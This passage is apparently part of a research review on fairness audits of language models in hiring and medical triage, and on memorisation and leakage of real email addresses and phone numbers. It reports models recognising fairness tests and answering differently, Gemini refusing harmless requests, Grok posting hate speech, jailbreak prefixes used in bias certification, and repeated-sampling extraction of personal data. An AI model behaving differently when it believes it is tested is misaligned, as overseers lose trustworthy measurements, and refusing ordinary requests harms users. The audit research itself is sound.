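The simplest rule requires that a model not know the protected trait. Goldman Sachs, which managed the Apple Card, used this defense after married couples noticed that the card gave wives much lower credit limits than their husbands, saying that it did not base decisions on gender. A language model cannot meet this standard because its training text is full of references to such traits, and it can infer them from other clues, such as a person's posts on Reddit. Deleting the references also damages the text. In one of the paper's examples, Alice had an easy time on a trip to South America because she grew up in Portugal. If a program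 replaces "Portugal" with "a country", the reader can no longer work out that Alice probably went to Brazil, where people speak Portuguese.

Another definition compares a person's actual result with the result they would have had as a member of a different group. The usual check is a counterfactual test, which changes only a person's name or stated group and looks for a change in the answer. This is easy to program, but Anthis and colleagues point out that someone who had grown up in another group would differ in more than the words a tester can swap. They might have gone to a different school or had different first jobs, for example, and the test leaves those lines of the CV unchanged.

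Equal error rates and equal selection rates can only be measured over a defined population. A court's risk tool may serve one county, but anyone can use a chatbot, and Anthis and colleagues cite a 2021 proof that no model useful in practice can be fair to every population it might be used on. Different uses also need different information. A lender should ignore a customer's sex, but a doctor may need to know a patient's, so removing it from the model to suit the lender would make the model less useful to the doctor. Attempts to remove such information also often fail. Later researchers found that methods for taking gender out of numerical representations of words, like the one Bolukbasi and colleagues published in 2016, mostly hid the bias rather than removing it.

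Fairness guarantees for individual models do not necessarily hold for a system that combines them. If an employer uses one model to summarise CVs and another to rank the summaries, each can pass its own fairness test while the combined system fails.

These are good reasons to distrust a vendor who advertises "a fair model", but they are much weaker objections to an employer who wants fair summaries for one kind of job, with a known pool of applicants and a legal list of protected traits. Anthis and colleagues recommend tests for specific contexts like this. They acknowledge that they did not develop their argument mathematically and that new definitions designed for general-purpose models might escape it. They also leave open how far a model could partly satisfy the existing definitions. "Impossibility" is therefore a strong word for their result, which shows that the known definitions do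 not carry over to a model with no fixed use.

### Tests that disagree about the same models

Even for a narrower use, someone still has to choose which fairness test to run. Four case studies by Zollo and colleagues show that a model can look fair under one test or setting and unfair under another. One was the experiment with CV summaries, in which the name-blind version reduced bias.

In that experiment, Zollo and colleagues wrote 250 artificial CVs for a social worker's job and gave each one a typically white, Black, Asian and Hispanic name in turn. Five small models then summarised the CVs. The researchers scored the summaries with ROUGE, a standard measure of quality that counts how many words and phrases a summary shares with a reference summary. For every model, the scores were almost the same across the groups. Llama-2-7B also scored highest overall, so a developer could have chosen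 it and reported that it was fair. But when the researchers used another model to choose whom to interview from Llama-2-7B's summaries, it selected white candidates about 5% more often than Black or Hispanic ones. With Gemma-2-2B's summaries, the largest gap between groups was under 2%.

One pair of summaries shows how ROUGE failed. The summary for a fictional Diego Hernandez scored higher than the one for John Harris, who had the same CV, but it was about a quarter shorter and less positive, and only Harris got an interview. Measures of length, tone and words suggesting reliability or emotional intelligence would have identified Gemma-2-2B as the fairer model. But Zollo and colleagues compared these measures with the interview results for the same few models, so the measures may not work as well elsewhere.

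The other three studies concerned offensive or sexualised outputs:

- Seven models each wrote 1,000 questions meant to provoke abuse of women, and four chatbots answered them. Across all the questions, Llama3-8B appeared to be the most easily provoked. A tester who used only the questions written by Mistral-7B would have concluded that it was the safest.
- Gemma-2-2B looked more hostile to gay people than the larger Gemma-2-9B when the hostile question came first. When it followed a few ordinary exchanges about mathematics or health, the larger model looked worse.
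- Stable Diffusion 3, an image generator, portrayed women of four ethnic groups with similar levels of sexualisation at a low value of one setting. At higher values, which users can choose for themselves, the level rose sharply for Latina women only.

The studies show that reasonable tests can disagree, even though the models are small and old and the manager is simulated rather than a real recruiter. A law that requires a fairness test without specifying which one therefore lets a developer try several and report the one its model passes. Zollo and colleagues recommend using a range of tests together and publishing the code and prompts so that others can repeat them.

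### Certificates for a defined set of prompts

Another approach is to specify exactly which prompts a claim covers and how to judge the answers. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) describes checking that a model is fair on every input as "futile", because there will always be some prompt that produces a biased answer. It proposes measuring how likely biased answers are instead. The published version of this work, by Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, issues certificates as follows:

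1. Take two prompts that differ only in the group they mention, such as requests to complete a sentence about a profession for a man and for a woman.
2. Draw a random prefix and put it in front of both prompts.
3. Have the model answer both, and have a program called a bias detector compare the answers.
4. Repeat this 50 times with new prefixes, and use the number of unbiased results to calculate a range that contains the true probability of an unbiased result with 95% confidence.

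Some prefixes were random strings of tokens, and others were mixtures of jailbreaks, which are texts people have written to get around a model's safety training. The table gives averages over 250 sentences about professions. The first column shows how often the answers were unbiased without any prefix, and the other two show the certified range.

| Model | No prefix | Random tokens | Mixed jailbreaks |
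|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 93–100% | 92–100% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 92–100% | 80–96% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, safety filters off | 99.2% | 92–100% | 60–83% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 92–100% | 44–67% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 92–100% | 22–42% |

All five models would have scored nearly perfectly on an ordinary test without prefixes. GPT-4 also gave unbiased answers 99.9% of the time when Chaudhary and colleagues used their main jailbreak unaltered, so only the mixtures exposed its weakness.

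The method has the usual limits of sampling. If all 50 results are unbiased, the lower end of the range is about 93%, so even the best possible certificate can't rule out bias in about 7% of results. Certifying that 99.9% of results are unbiased would take about 3,700 unbiased results in a row for each pair of prompts. Each range also has up to a 5% chance of missing the true value, so about 12 of the 250 could be wrong.

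Much also depends on the bias detector, which for professions agreed with human judges in only 76% of cases. Refusals usually counted as unbiased, so a model that refused every request would receive a very good certificate. The method excludes questions where the group is properly relevant, such as how to prepare for becoming a parent, though these are some of the hardest cases for a fairness rule. It covers average behaviour over the chosen prefixes, not the worst an attacker could achieve.

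As *Compared to What?* (2026) notes, tests that compare paired prompts also assume that the group caused any difference between the answers. But rewording a prompt can change the answer too. That was probably a small problem for the sentences about professions, where the detector found almost no bias without a prefix.

An employer could adapt the method by using real CVs with different names and asking recruiters to judge the summaries. Chaudhary and colleagues leave the choice of detector open to allow such adaptations, and cite Anthis and colleagues to support letting the people affected in each field decide what counts as bias. The certificate would then cover that employer's applicants, judged by its own idea of fairness.

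Developers can also try to reduce bias while a model generates text. *COFT* (2026) describes a method that constrains generation so that answers vary less when the group in the prompt changes. On two older open models, it reduced measured bias by roughly 20% to 40% compared with the best rival method. This is useful, but it does not guarantee anything about a particular answer.

### Instructions that went wrong

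Developers without a formal rule can still train or instruct a model to behave fairly, and this often works. Anthis and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which simply telling models to avoid harmful outputs greatly improved their results on tests of bias. But a model applies such guidance to every prompt, including many the developers never considered.

In February 2024, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from creating pictures of people, three weeks after launching the feature. According to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024), the tool had produced Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and had apparently refused to draw white people. Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, since someone who asks for football players probably doesn't want them all to be of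 one ethnicity. But the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become far more cautious than Google intended, refusing harmless requests.

A program could check whether a set of pictures shows a range of people. It is harder to write an exception for requests where a range would be wrong, because the rule would have to specify for every possible request whether variety would be welcome, irrelevant or false. Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, said of the repaired version, "I can't promise that Gemini won't occasionally generate embarrassing, inaccurate or offensive results". He promised only that the company would act whenever it identified a problem.

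The second case involved Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI that replies to posts on the social network X. In July 2025, it posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, xAI said an update on the night of July 7 had accidentally restored a set of old instructions, which remained live for 16 hours.

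Willison (2025) reproduces the three instructions that xAI blamed. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another was to understand the tone and context of a post and reflect them in the response, and the third was to reply like a human and be engaging. None of them mentions Jews or Hitler. The last two would be harmless in most conversations, but in a thread full of hate speech, a reply that reflects the tone is also hate speech. The company said that the instructions had led Grok to ignore its core values in some cases and to reinforce whatever leanings users had already shown.

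Outsiders cannot fully confirm this account. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI had changed Grok's public instructions a few days earlier, over the July 4 weekend, telling it to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Willison also found that the line about offending people did not appear in the history of xAI's published instructions. The company may be right about the cause, but it had openly asked for a chatbot willing to offend, so the outcome was less accidental than Google's.

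While Grok's posts were still spreading, xAI said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X" (Bloomberg Government, *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts*, 2025). Enforcing such a ban requires a filter that can distinguish hate speech from posts that quote or condemn it.

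## What tests of hiring and medical decisions show about discrimination

Economists tested for discrimination in hiring long before employers used AI, by sending employers invented CVs that matched in everything except the name and comparing how often each group got a call. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that employers in Boston and Chicago called applicants with typically white names 50% more often than those with typically Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. A later team sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies and found a gap of 2.1 points, or 1.6 after allowing for differences between employers and types of job.

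A researcher can test a language model on thousands of such pairs in a day. Some tests have found gaps in favour of white applicants, some have found gaps in favour of Black applicants, and others have found no gap. Part of the disagreement comes from real differences between models, and the rest comes from what testers ask the models to do and how they count the answers.

### Fourteen models and one yes-or-no question

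In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of CVs based on about 6,000 real US adverts for entry-level jobs. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and only their names differed. Each model, set to a temperature of zero, acted as a hiring manager and answered "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

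A pair shows a preference only if the two candidates get different answers. With GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, only the candidate with the white name got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the candidate with the Black name did in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, so candidates with white names got a "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often, about the same gap as with the human employers in the larger experiment.

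None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, although two of those nine gaps could be due to chance given how many models the researchers tested. The other four showed no clear gap. The results for gender were similar, with GPT-3.5 favouring men and most later models favouring women. Five of the models illustrate the range:

| Model | Gap by race (points) | Gap by gender (points) |
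|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.67 for Black names | 0.18 for women |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.37 for Black names | none detected |
| GPT-5.4-mini | none detected | none detected |

Gao and colleagues describe this as a reversal between generations of models, and suspect that developers' later training caused it. They did not test that explanation, and the older generation consists of only one model. The evidence that later models do not share GPT-3.5's preference is much stronger, since it covers models from eight companies.

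The prompts were also simple. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks that used realistic detail about the employer. In that experiment, the added detail produced gaps of up to 12 points in favour of Black and female candidates, and simple instructions to avoid bias no longer worked.

### Other questions, other answers

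Vohra and Ravikiran's hiring test, in which rewording the instructions made no difference, was part of a larger audit. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated each person from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision, or ranked four people. The researchers planned 36 comparisons between groups. About two would look significant by chance even if the models treated everyone alike, so the researchers applied a stricter standard, which none of the comparisons met.

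The advantage of being listed first was about twice the largest demographic difference in the rankings, though the estimates are too uncertain to establish that it was larger. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore improve fairness as much by shuffling the list as by guarding against bias based on names.

Finding no bias means little unless the test could have detected one, so Vohra and Ravikiran added biases of known size to some of the data. Their method measured a large bias almost exactly but could not distinguish the smallest from zero. With extra data, they ruled out a penalty for Black job applicants of more than about 0.05 places in a list of four. They could not rule out penalties of up to 0.13 places for loans and 0.23 places for emergency care.

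In Vohra and Ravikiran's yes-or-no hiring decisions, the average shortlisting rates across five models differed by 0.2 points between Black and white applicants, and the 95% confidence interval excluded a gap of more than half a point in either direction. Most of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found in later models were larger than that. An average over five models could hide such gaps. One model, Qwen3.5-397B, appears in both studies, and it favoured Black names by 1.04 points in the earlier study. The two teams also used different CVs and names, and Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 basic profiles for each type of decision. Both results may therefore be correct for the materials each team used.

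Asking about pay instead of interviews can reverse the result. Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymous CVs and made 12 versions of each, one for each combination of two genders and six ethnic groups, with identical work history, education and skills. Male versions had "Mr.", "he/him" and words such as "decisive", while female versions had "Mrs." or "Ms.", "she/her" and words such as "empathetic". Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert. Every model gave the male versions a higher average salary in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

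In one study, a DeepSeek model favoured women for interviews, and in the other, a DeepSeek model, perhaps a different version, estimated higher salaries for men. These findings are compatible because only the salary study's CVs contained gendered wording. But an employer that checked only who got an interview could miss a bias in the salaries the model suggested.

### Changes that cancel out in the average

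All these results compare group averages. Nghiem and colleagues found almost no average differences in the nearly one million CV summaries they collected. Changing the name altered the average length by less than one token and the average sentiment by less than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1.

They then looked at how often large changes occurred. They generated every summary twice under the same name and scored each closing sentence for how subjective it was and how much initiative it credited to the candidate. They set a threshold that only 5% of the changes between these repeats exceeded. For the three open-weight models, changing the name produced a shift above this threshold more often than rerunning the same prompt did, while for GPT-4o-mini it did so about equally often.

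To see whether this mattered, Nghiem and colleagues had two models score 5,000 sets of eight versions, which differed only in the name, out of ten. When they read the original CVs, some racial groups scored consistently higher than others. When they read only the closing sentence of the summary, that pattern almost disappeared, but each candidate's score depended more on the name:

| Judge and text it read | Sets whose scores differed by 2 points or more | Pairs of names with opposite decisions (pass mark 6) |
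|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, original CV | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini, closing sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemma, original CV | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma, closing sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |

A test of averages misses this because changes in opposite directions can cancel out. Suppose that changing the name on 1,000 CVs turns 50 rejections into interviews and 50 interviews into rejections. The two sets of names then have the same interview rate, although changing the name changed the result for 100 applicants. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B. Its answers differed in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but roughly 2,180 of those favoured the Black name and 1,460 the white one, which left a gap of only three percentage points.

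The name may not have caused many of these changes, since 72% to 88% of the summaries that changed a lot under a new name also changed a lot when rerun under the same name. The name still seems to have some effect, because large changes were more common when the two names came from different racial groups than when they came from the same group.

The overlap also suggests a simple safeguard for employers, which is to generate every summary twice and have a person review those that change most. Nghiem and colleagues estimate that this would catch about three-quarters of the summaries most sensitive to an applicant's name, without recording anyone's race.

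### How often a model disagrees with itself

Many audits report a flip rate, the share of cases in which the answer changes when only the person's group changes. To interpret it, a tester also needs the instability floor, the share of cases in which the answer changes when the tester reruns the same prompt.

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often models making a series of clinical decisions gave different answers to the same input. They wrote 16 descriptions of invented patients, ran each one ten times, and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run, such as whether to admit the patient. They then compared each decision across every pair of runs for the same patient. For their main model, which the software identified as Claude Haiku 4.5, the decision differed in 374 of 4,320 comparisons, or 8.7%.

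The rate ranged from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for advising caution with a controlled drug. The prompt gave no criteria for the caution decision, so some of that variation may reflect a vague question. Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, and the two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest floors. A tester therefore can't assume that one model's floor applies to another. These figures are approximate because they come from only 16 patients.

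The floor matters because a real bias can add surprisingly little to it. Suppose a model recommends intensive care with probability p when the prompt describes a patient as white, and with probability q when it describes the same patient as Black. Two runs of the first prompt disagree if one gives "yes" and the other "no", which can happen in either order:

floor for the first prompt = 2p(1 − p)

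The floor for the second prompt is 2q(1 − q) in the same way. If the tester instead runs each prompt once and compares the answers, the chance that they differ is

flip rate = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq

The average of the two floors is p + q − p² − q². Subtracting this from the flip rate leaves p² − 2pq + q², which is (q − p)². So:

expected flip rate = average floor + (q − p)²

If a model recommends intensive care with probability p = 0.3 for one group and q = 0.4 for the other, the flip rate between groups is 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46. The floors, which are the flip rates between identical prompts, are 0.42 for the first group and 0.48 for the second, with an average of 0.45. The flip rate between groups is therefore only one point above the average floor, although the model recommends intensive care ten points more often for the second group. A tester who measured only the second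 group's floor would find fewer changes between groups than between identical prompts, and might wrongly conclude that the patient's race made no difference.

The tester can avoid this by counting how many changes go in each direction. With 1,000 such patients, only the Black version would get a "yes" in about 280 cases (0.4 × 0.7), and only the white version in about 180 (0.3 × 0.6). If race had no effect, a split that uneven would occur less than once in 100,000 tests. Gao and colleagues counted their CVs this way. But this method can still miss biases that favour different groups in different cases. The tester has to run both versions of each case many times to find those.

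Another mistake makes bias look larger than it is. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) point out that some audits compare the gap between the highest and lowest of several groups with the difference between two repeated runs. The highest and lowest of six random numbers are on average 2.25 times as far apart as two random numbers, so an audit of six groups would report a large bias in a model that had none. The researchers made this error in an early draft, where a ratio of about 2.4 looked like a substantial disparity. After correcting it, they found only a small effect in hiring, with typically white male names receiving the lowest scores. Three of the four models they tested came from one company.

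### Emergency care and pain relief

In medical audits, the direction of the changes matters as much as their number. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) varied the gender and first name of emergency patients and tested how five models rated their urgency. The table gives the range of ratios across five racial groups. A ratio above 1 means the model gave women too low a priority more often than it did men.

| Model | Flip rate | Ratio of women to men given too low a priority |
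|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43–45% | 0.85–0.95 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12–14% | 0.84–1.24 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11–13% | 1.14–1.46 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 11–15% | 1.92–2.79 |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9–12% | 0.77–1.27 |

Nemotron-3-Super had by far the highest flip rate, but its changes went almost equally in both directions. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer much less often, usually to the disadvantage of women. Gemini 3 Flash treated men and women under 45 about equally, with a ratio of 0.91, but among patients over 65 the ratio was 2.13. According to Bellibatlu and colleagues, the audit did not report an instability floor, so it is unknown how many of Nemotron's changes were related to gender.

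A hospital cannot rely on a larger or more specialised model to avoid the problem. In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani (2026) tested ten open models on emergency cases involving children. Larger models and models trained on medical text were not consistently less sensitive to details such as a family's background, and several were more sensitive.

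The most thorough of the recent medical audits found much less bias. Studies of US doctors have repeatedly found that they give Black and Hispanic patients less pain relief than white patients, and a model might learn this pattern from medical text. Young and Matthews (2026), who also carried out the *EQUITRIAGE* audit, tested for it in two studies, reported in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* In the first, four open-weight models assessed six patients in acute pain. In the second, 17 models in 24 configurations assessed the same six patients, and most also assessed 50 cases written by a clinician. The researchers varied the patient in each case across four races and two sexes, which the prompt either stated or implied through the patient's name.

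None of the 1,386 differences tested in the second study was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The pain ratings come close to positive evidence of equal treatment. On the clinician's cases, Young and Matthews showed that 237 of 238 differences were smaller than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. When they corrected within each model separately, six differences remained significant, all in favour of Black patients.

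The evidence on strong painkillers is weaker. The first study could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often a model recommended a strong opioid. If a model recommended one for 50% of white patients and 30% of Black patients, the study might not have detected the difference. In the second study, Young and Matthews narrowed this range considerably, but the range needed to cover every comparison on the clinician's cases still included differences of up to about 16 points. In nine of the 17 configurations tested on those cases, the model offered an opioid to at least 95% of the white men, so no other group could have been offered one much more often.

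The audit also shows how easily a test can produce a false result. In a pilot, each case included the patient's own pain rating, and the models mostly copied it. A tester using those cases would have found equal treatment without testing the models' judgement. In the main study, one model, Gemma 3 12B, seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than that of white men. Most of the difference came from one name, Greg Baker. The other white man in the study, Todd Walsh, got much the same ratings as everyone else. If Young and Matthews had used only one name per group, as some audits do, they might have reported a bias against white men.

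In these tests, the choice of model affected the recommended opioid dose far more than the patient's race or sex did. The share of responses that recommended the higher dose for the white male patient ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model. Gemma 3 12B recommended the higher dose about 25 percentage points more often when it ran at full precision on a company's servers than when it ran in compressed form on a local computer. The two set-ups also used different software, so compression may not be the cause.

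### Whether removing names helps

Keita and colleagues estimated how much of the salary gap an employer could remove by deleting names. In 300 of their CVs, they swapped the name, title and pronouns between the male and female versions but kept the descriptive words. For models in the role of an ordinary recruiter, the name, title and pronouns accounted for 32% of the salary gap with Mistral, 36% with Llama and 59% with DeepSeek, and for no detectable part with GPT-4o-mini. The rest came from words such as "decisive" and "empathetic", so deleting the names would have left much of the gap in place. But the researchers chose those words to fit stereotypes, and real CVs may differ less between men and women.

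A model can also work out someone's ethnicity and gender from a CV without a name. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, wrote 100 CVs for jobs in Singapore and added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of four ethnic groups and two genders. The models they tested identified both almost perfectly. When 18 models compared or scored the candidates, they tended to favour details associated with Chinese and white men, and asking the models for an explanation sometimes made the differences larger.

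Tan and colleagues found that languages were enough to reveal ethnicity, but deleting them too may not hide a candidate's background. In *Beyond the Name*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested this on 620 Australian CVs that all listed English as the only language. Nine open-weight models still identified the candidate's background about 76% of the time from descriptions of community work and interests. They were always right when the clues were obvious. When the clues were faint, the success rate ranged from 9% to 69%, depending on the model.

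But a model that recognises someone's background may not act on it. Chen and Xiao found that any common effect of background on a candidate's score was smaller than 0.13 points out of 100. The models appeared severely biased when they had to choose between two CVs and could not declare a tie. The selection ratio compared with Anglo-Australian candidates was then 0.39, far below the 0.8 that US regulators treat as a warning sign. When Chen and Xiao allowed ties, seven of the nine models rated at least 94% of pairs equal and the apparent bias disappeared. The forced choices had mostly depended on which CV came first and how complete it looked.

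Tan and colleagues did allow ties, so the same explanation does not account for their result. Among other things, they measured how often a group's CV got the top score for a job. A single point out of 100 can lose a candidate first place, even though it would barely change an average. The measure is realistic if an employer interviews only the highest scorers. Chen and Xiao calculated it for their candidates too, but their results were too imprecise to show a pattern, and the order of the groups changed from model to model.

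Removing names is still worth doing where the task allows it, because it costs almost nothing.

### Bias triggered by dialect

The way a person writes can also hint at their race after anonymisation. In 2024, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues showed that language models attached more negative traits to text in African American English than to the same content in standard English, and matched its writers with less prestigious jobs. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) recounts that the same models expressed comparatively positive views of African Americans when a prompt mentioned race openly. Training had apparently taught the models to respond more favourably to explicit mentions of race without removing their bias against the dialect.

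Those models are now old, but the effect has persisted in newer ones. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version. Three models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B, rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, politeness and aggression. The models rated the African American English versions less favourably, and the difference grew when they rated both versions side by side. It also grew when the prompt named the dialect, which is the opposite of what the 2024 research would suggest.

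Kondapally and colleagues then trained models to give both versions of a tweet the same scores. This reduced bias on some traits when the models scored one tweet at a time, but the improvement often did not carry over to direct comparisons.

Neither study shows how often a real applicant would lose an interview because of dialect. Rating the writer of a tweet is a different task from assessing a CV, and most people write job applications more formally than they write online. The finding matters more when people write as they speak, such as when a patient describes symptoms to a chatbot. An audit that changes only names would not detect discrimination based on dialect.

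### What a clean audit can support

In these audits, the direction of bias depends on the model, the decision and the clue to race. The audits therefore do not support the claim that language models in general favour white applicants, or that they now favour Black ones. An employer that corrects for a supposed bias against one group without testing its own system could easily create a bias against another.

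A test that finds no discrimination does not prove that a system is fair, partly because models often recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one CV under different names and later asked what the request had been for. The models identified it as a fairness test unprompted 89% of the time, and in every such case they had ranked all four candidates equal. They also ranked the candidates equal when the copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the equal rankings were not necessarily hiding a preference. But such a test does not show how a model ranks candidates whose CVs differ in quality. When the researchers disguised the test by varying the quality of the CVs, the models identified it as a fairness test unprompted only 2% of the time.

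Most employers also have too few applicants to detect a bias of realistic size. A paired test's margin of error depends on the number of pairs and how often the two answers differ. With 24,024 pairs, Gao and colleagues could measure GPT-3.5's preference for white names to within about 0.3 points. An employer's test with 300 pairs would have a margin of error of about 2.7 points, which is larger than the bias itself, and would miss that bias about two times in three.

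## Whether models give out personal information from their training data

Language models sometimes give out real people's email addresses and phone numbers from their training text, mostly ones that appear there many times. Researchers disagree about how many of these leaks come from memory and how many are guesses based on common patterns, such as a first name and surname followed by "@gmail.com". A training method called differential privacy provably limits how much a model can reveal about any one training record, but so far it has made models much less capable.

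### What makes a model memorise

A model memorises training text when it stores the text in a form it can reproduce. Memorisation is a by-product of ordinary training, which adjusts the model's weights to make each next token of the training text more probable. General knowledge of English helps a model predict much of an email, but not the phone number in the signature. Training can make those digits more probable only by storing information specific to them, and each further copy of the email strengthens the effect.

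In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted hundreds of passages of training text from a language model, including some sensitive ones. In 2023, Milad Nasr and colleagues showed that commercial systems could also leak training text, despite their safeguards. Researchers have found that memorisation increases with the number of times a passage is repeated in the training data, the size of the model, and the amount of original text in the prompt.

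Makhlouf, Marquez and colleagues (2026), in *On the Privacy of LLMs*, measured all three effects on real contact details. They tested seven older open models trained on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes the Enron emails, and counted an address as leaked only if it appeared in those emails. Repetition made a large difference:

| Times an address appears in the training data | Number of such addresses | Share recovered in at least one test |
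|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,806 | 0.2% |
| 2–5 | 39,037 | 0.3% |
| 6–13 | 28,192 | 0.7% |
| 14–49 | 13,232 | 2.5% |
| 50 or more | 4,422 | 26.9% |

An address can easily reach 50 copies if it is in an email signature, because every quoted reply repeats it.

To isolate the effect of model size, Makhlouf and colleagues compared four models trained on the same data in the same order. From 5,000 prompts containing only a blank email header, the smallest model, with 70 million weights, produced one real address on average. The next three, in order of size, produced 6, 88 and 263, and the largest of the four had 1.4 billion weights. Context in the prompt mattered mainly for phone numbers. The largest model in the study, GPT-J-6B, produced 76 real phone numbers after blank headers and 180 after the opening words of real training emails.

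An employer that fine-tunes a model on its own records faces the same risk. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, added 800 email addresses and phone numbers to fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times. They then prompted four small models with the text that preceded each address or number. Two of the models reproduced at least half of the details that had appeared ten times. A third did so only at 50 repetitions, and the fourth never did. An employer therefore can't assume that a number of repetitions that is safe for one model is safe for another.

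### How repeated attempts turn a small chance into a likely leak

A leak that is unlikely in one attempt can become very likely over many. If a record appears with probability p per attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent attempts is one minus the chance that every attempt misses it:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing the record, a single attempt will almost certainly fail, but 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

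| Chance per attempt | Attempts for a 50% chance of a leak | Attempts for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 4 | 27 |
| 1% | 69 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 4,603 |
| 0.0001% | about 693,000 | about 4.6 million |

*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to show that the most common test of memorisation misses leaks. That test gives the model the start of a training passage, takes the most probable token at every step, and checks whether the result matches the original. In one of the paper's examples, the correct token ranked first for 36 steps and second at the next, so the test produced a different text and found no memorisation. With random sampling, the same model produced the whole 50-token continuation 16.2% of the time.

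A tester who has the model's token probabilities can calculate p by multiplying them, without generating any text. Hayes and colleagues checked the formula against 1,000 actual outputs for each of 250 passages, and the results matched.

Luo, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied this measure to personal data in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models*. They fine-tuned a model with 1.1 billion weights on the Enron emails and prompted it with the 100 tokens before an address, using only prompts that contained no other address. For 213 of 3,000 addresses, the model had at least a 50% chance of producing the address within 10,000 attempts. A chance of about one in 14,400 per attempt is enough to reach that level, so testing each prompt only a few times would miss most of these addresses.

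A provider can reduce the risk by limiting how many requests each user may make. However, an attacker doesn't need every attempt to succeed, because they can often check a phone number or email address by using it.

### Memory or guesswork

GPT-J-6B gave out more email addresses than any other model Makhlouf and colleagues tested. Over three runs of 5,000 blank headers, it produced an average of 374 different real Enron addresses per run. These made up 7.5% of the strings it produced that looked like email addresses, so studies that count every such string as a leak can greatly overstate the number of leaks. But 374 may be too low, because the researchers could not recognise real addresses from other parts of the training data.

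Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that most apparent leakage is not memorisation. They tested three multilingual models in 32 languages and measured how much of each correct answer was already in the prompt. If a prompt mentions Maria Lopez and the answer is marialopez@gmail.com, a model can work out the address from the name without having seen it before.

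The researchers first gave the models the text that came before a real email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed about 1.1% of the email addresses and 0.2% of the phone numbers. Nearly all of these successes came from prompts that contained most of the answer. In many of the phone number cases, the prompt included a fax number that differed by only a digit or two. When the researchers counted only prompts that contained less than half of the answer, the success rate fell to almost zero.

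They then gave the models a person's name and asked for the email address. The models rarely succeeded, and about 80% of the addresses they got right were Gmail addresses, most of which closely matched the name. The models could also construct addresses that were not in their training data if the prompt contained enough clues, which is strong evidence of guessing.

But cues in the prompt cannot explain everything. When Luo and colleagues asked for lists of email addresses or phone numbers without naming anyone, the largest model still produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers. The researchers call these numbers negligible because they made up less than 0.3% of what the model generated. Many of the outputs were also generic, such as addresses beginning with "info@". The rate is fairly described as negligible, but that does not help anyone whose private number was among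 the 2,074.

The blank headers in the GPT-J-6B test contained no names or addresses either. The model may still have guessed some of the 374 addresses by combining a common name with Enron's usual format. Guessing is less likely to explain why the success rate rose so sharply with repetition, or why the rate for phone numbers also rose, from 1.4% for numbers that appeared once to 26.3% for the most repeated. Some of the correct phone numbers could still be guesses, though, because numbers in one office often share their first digits.

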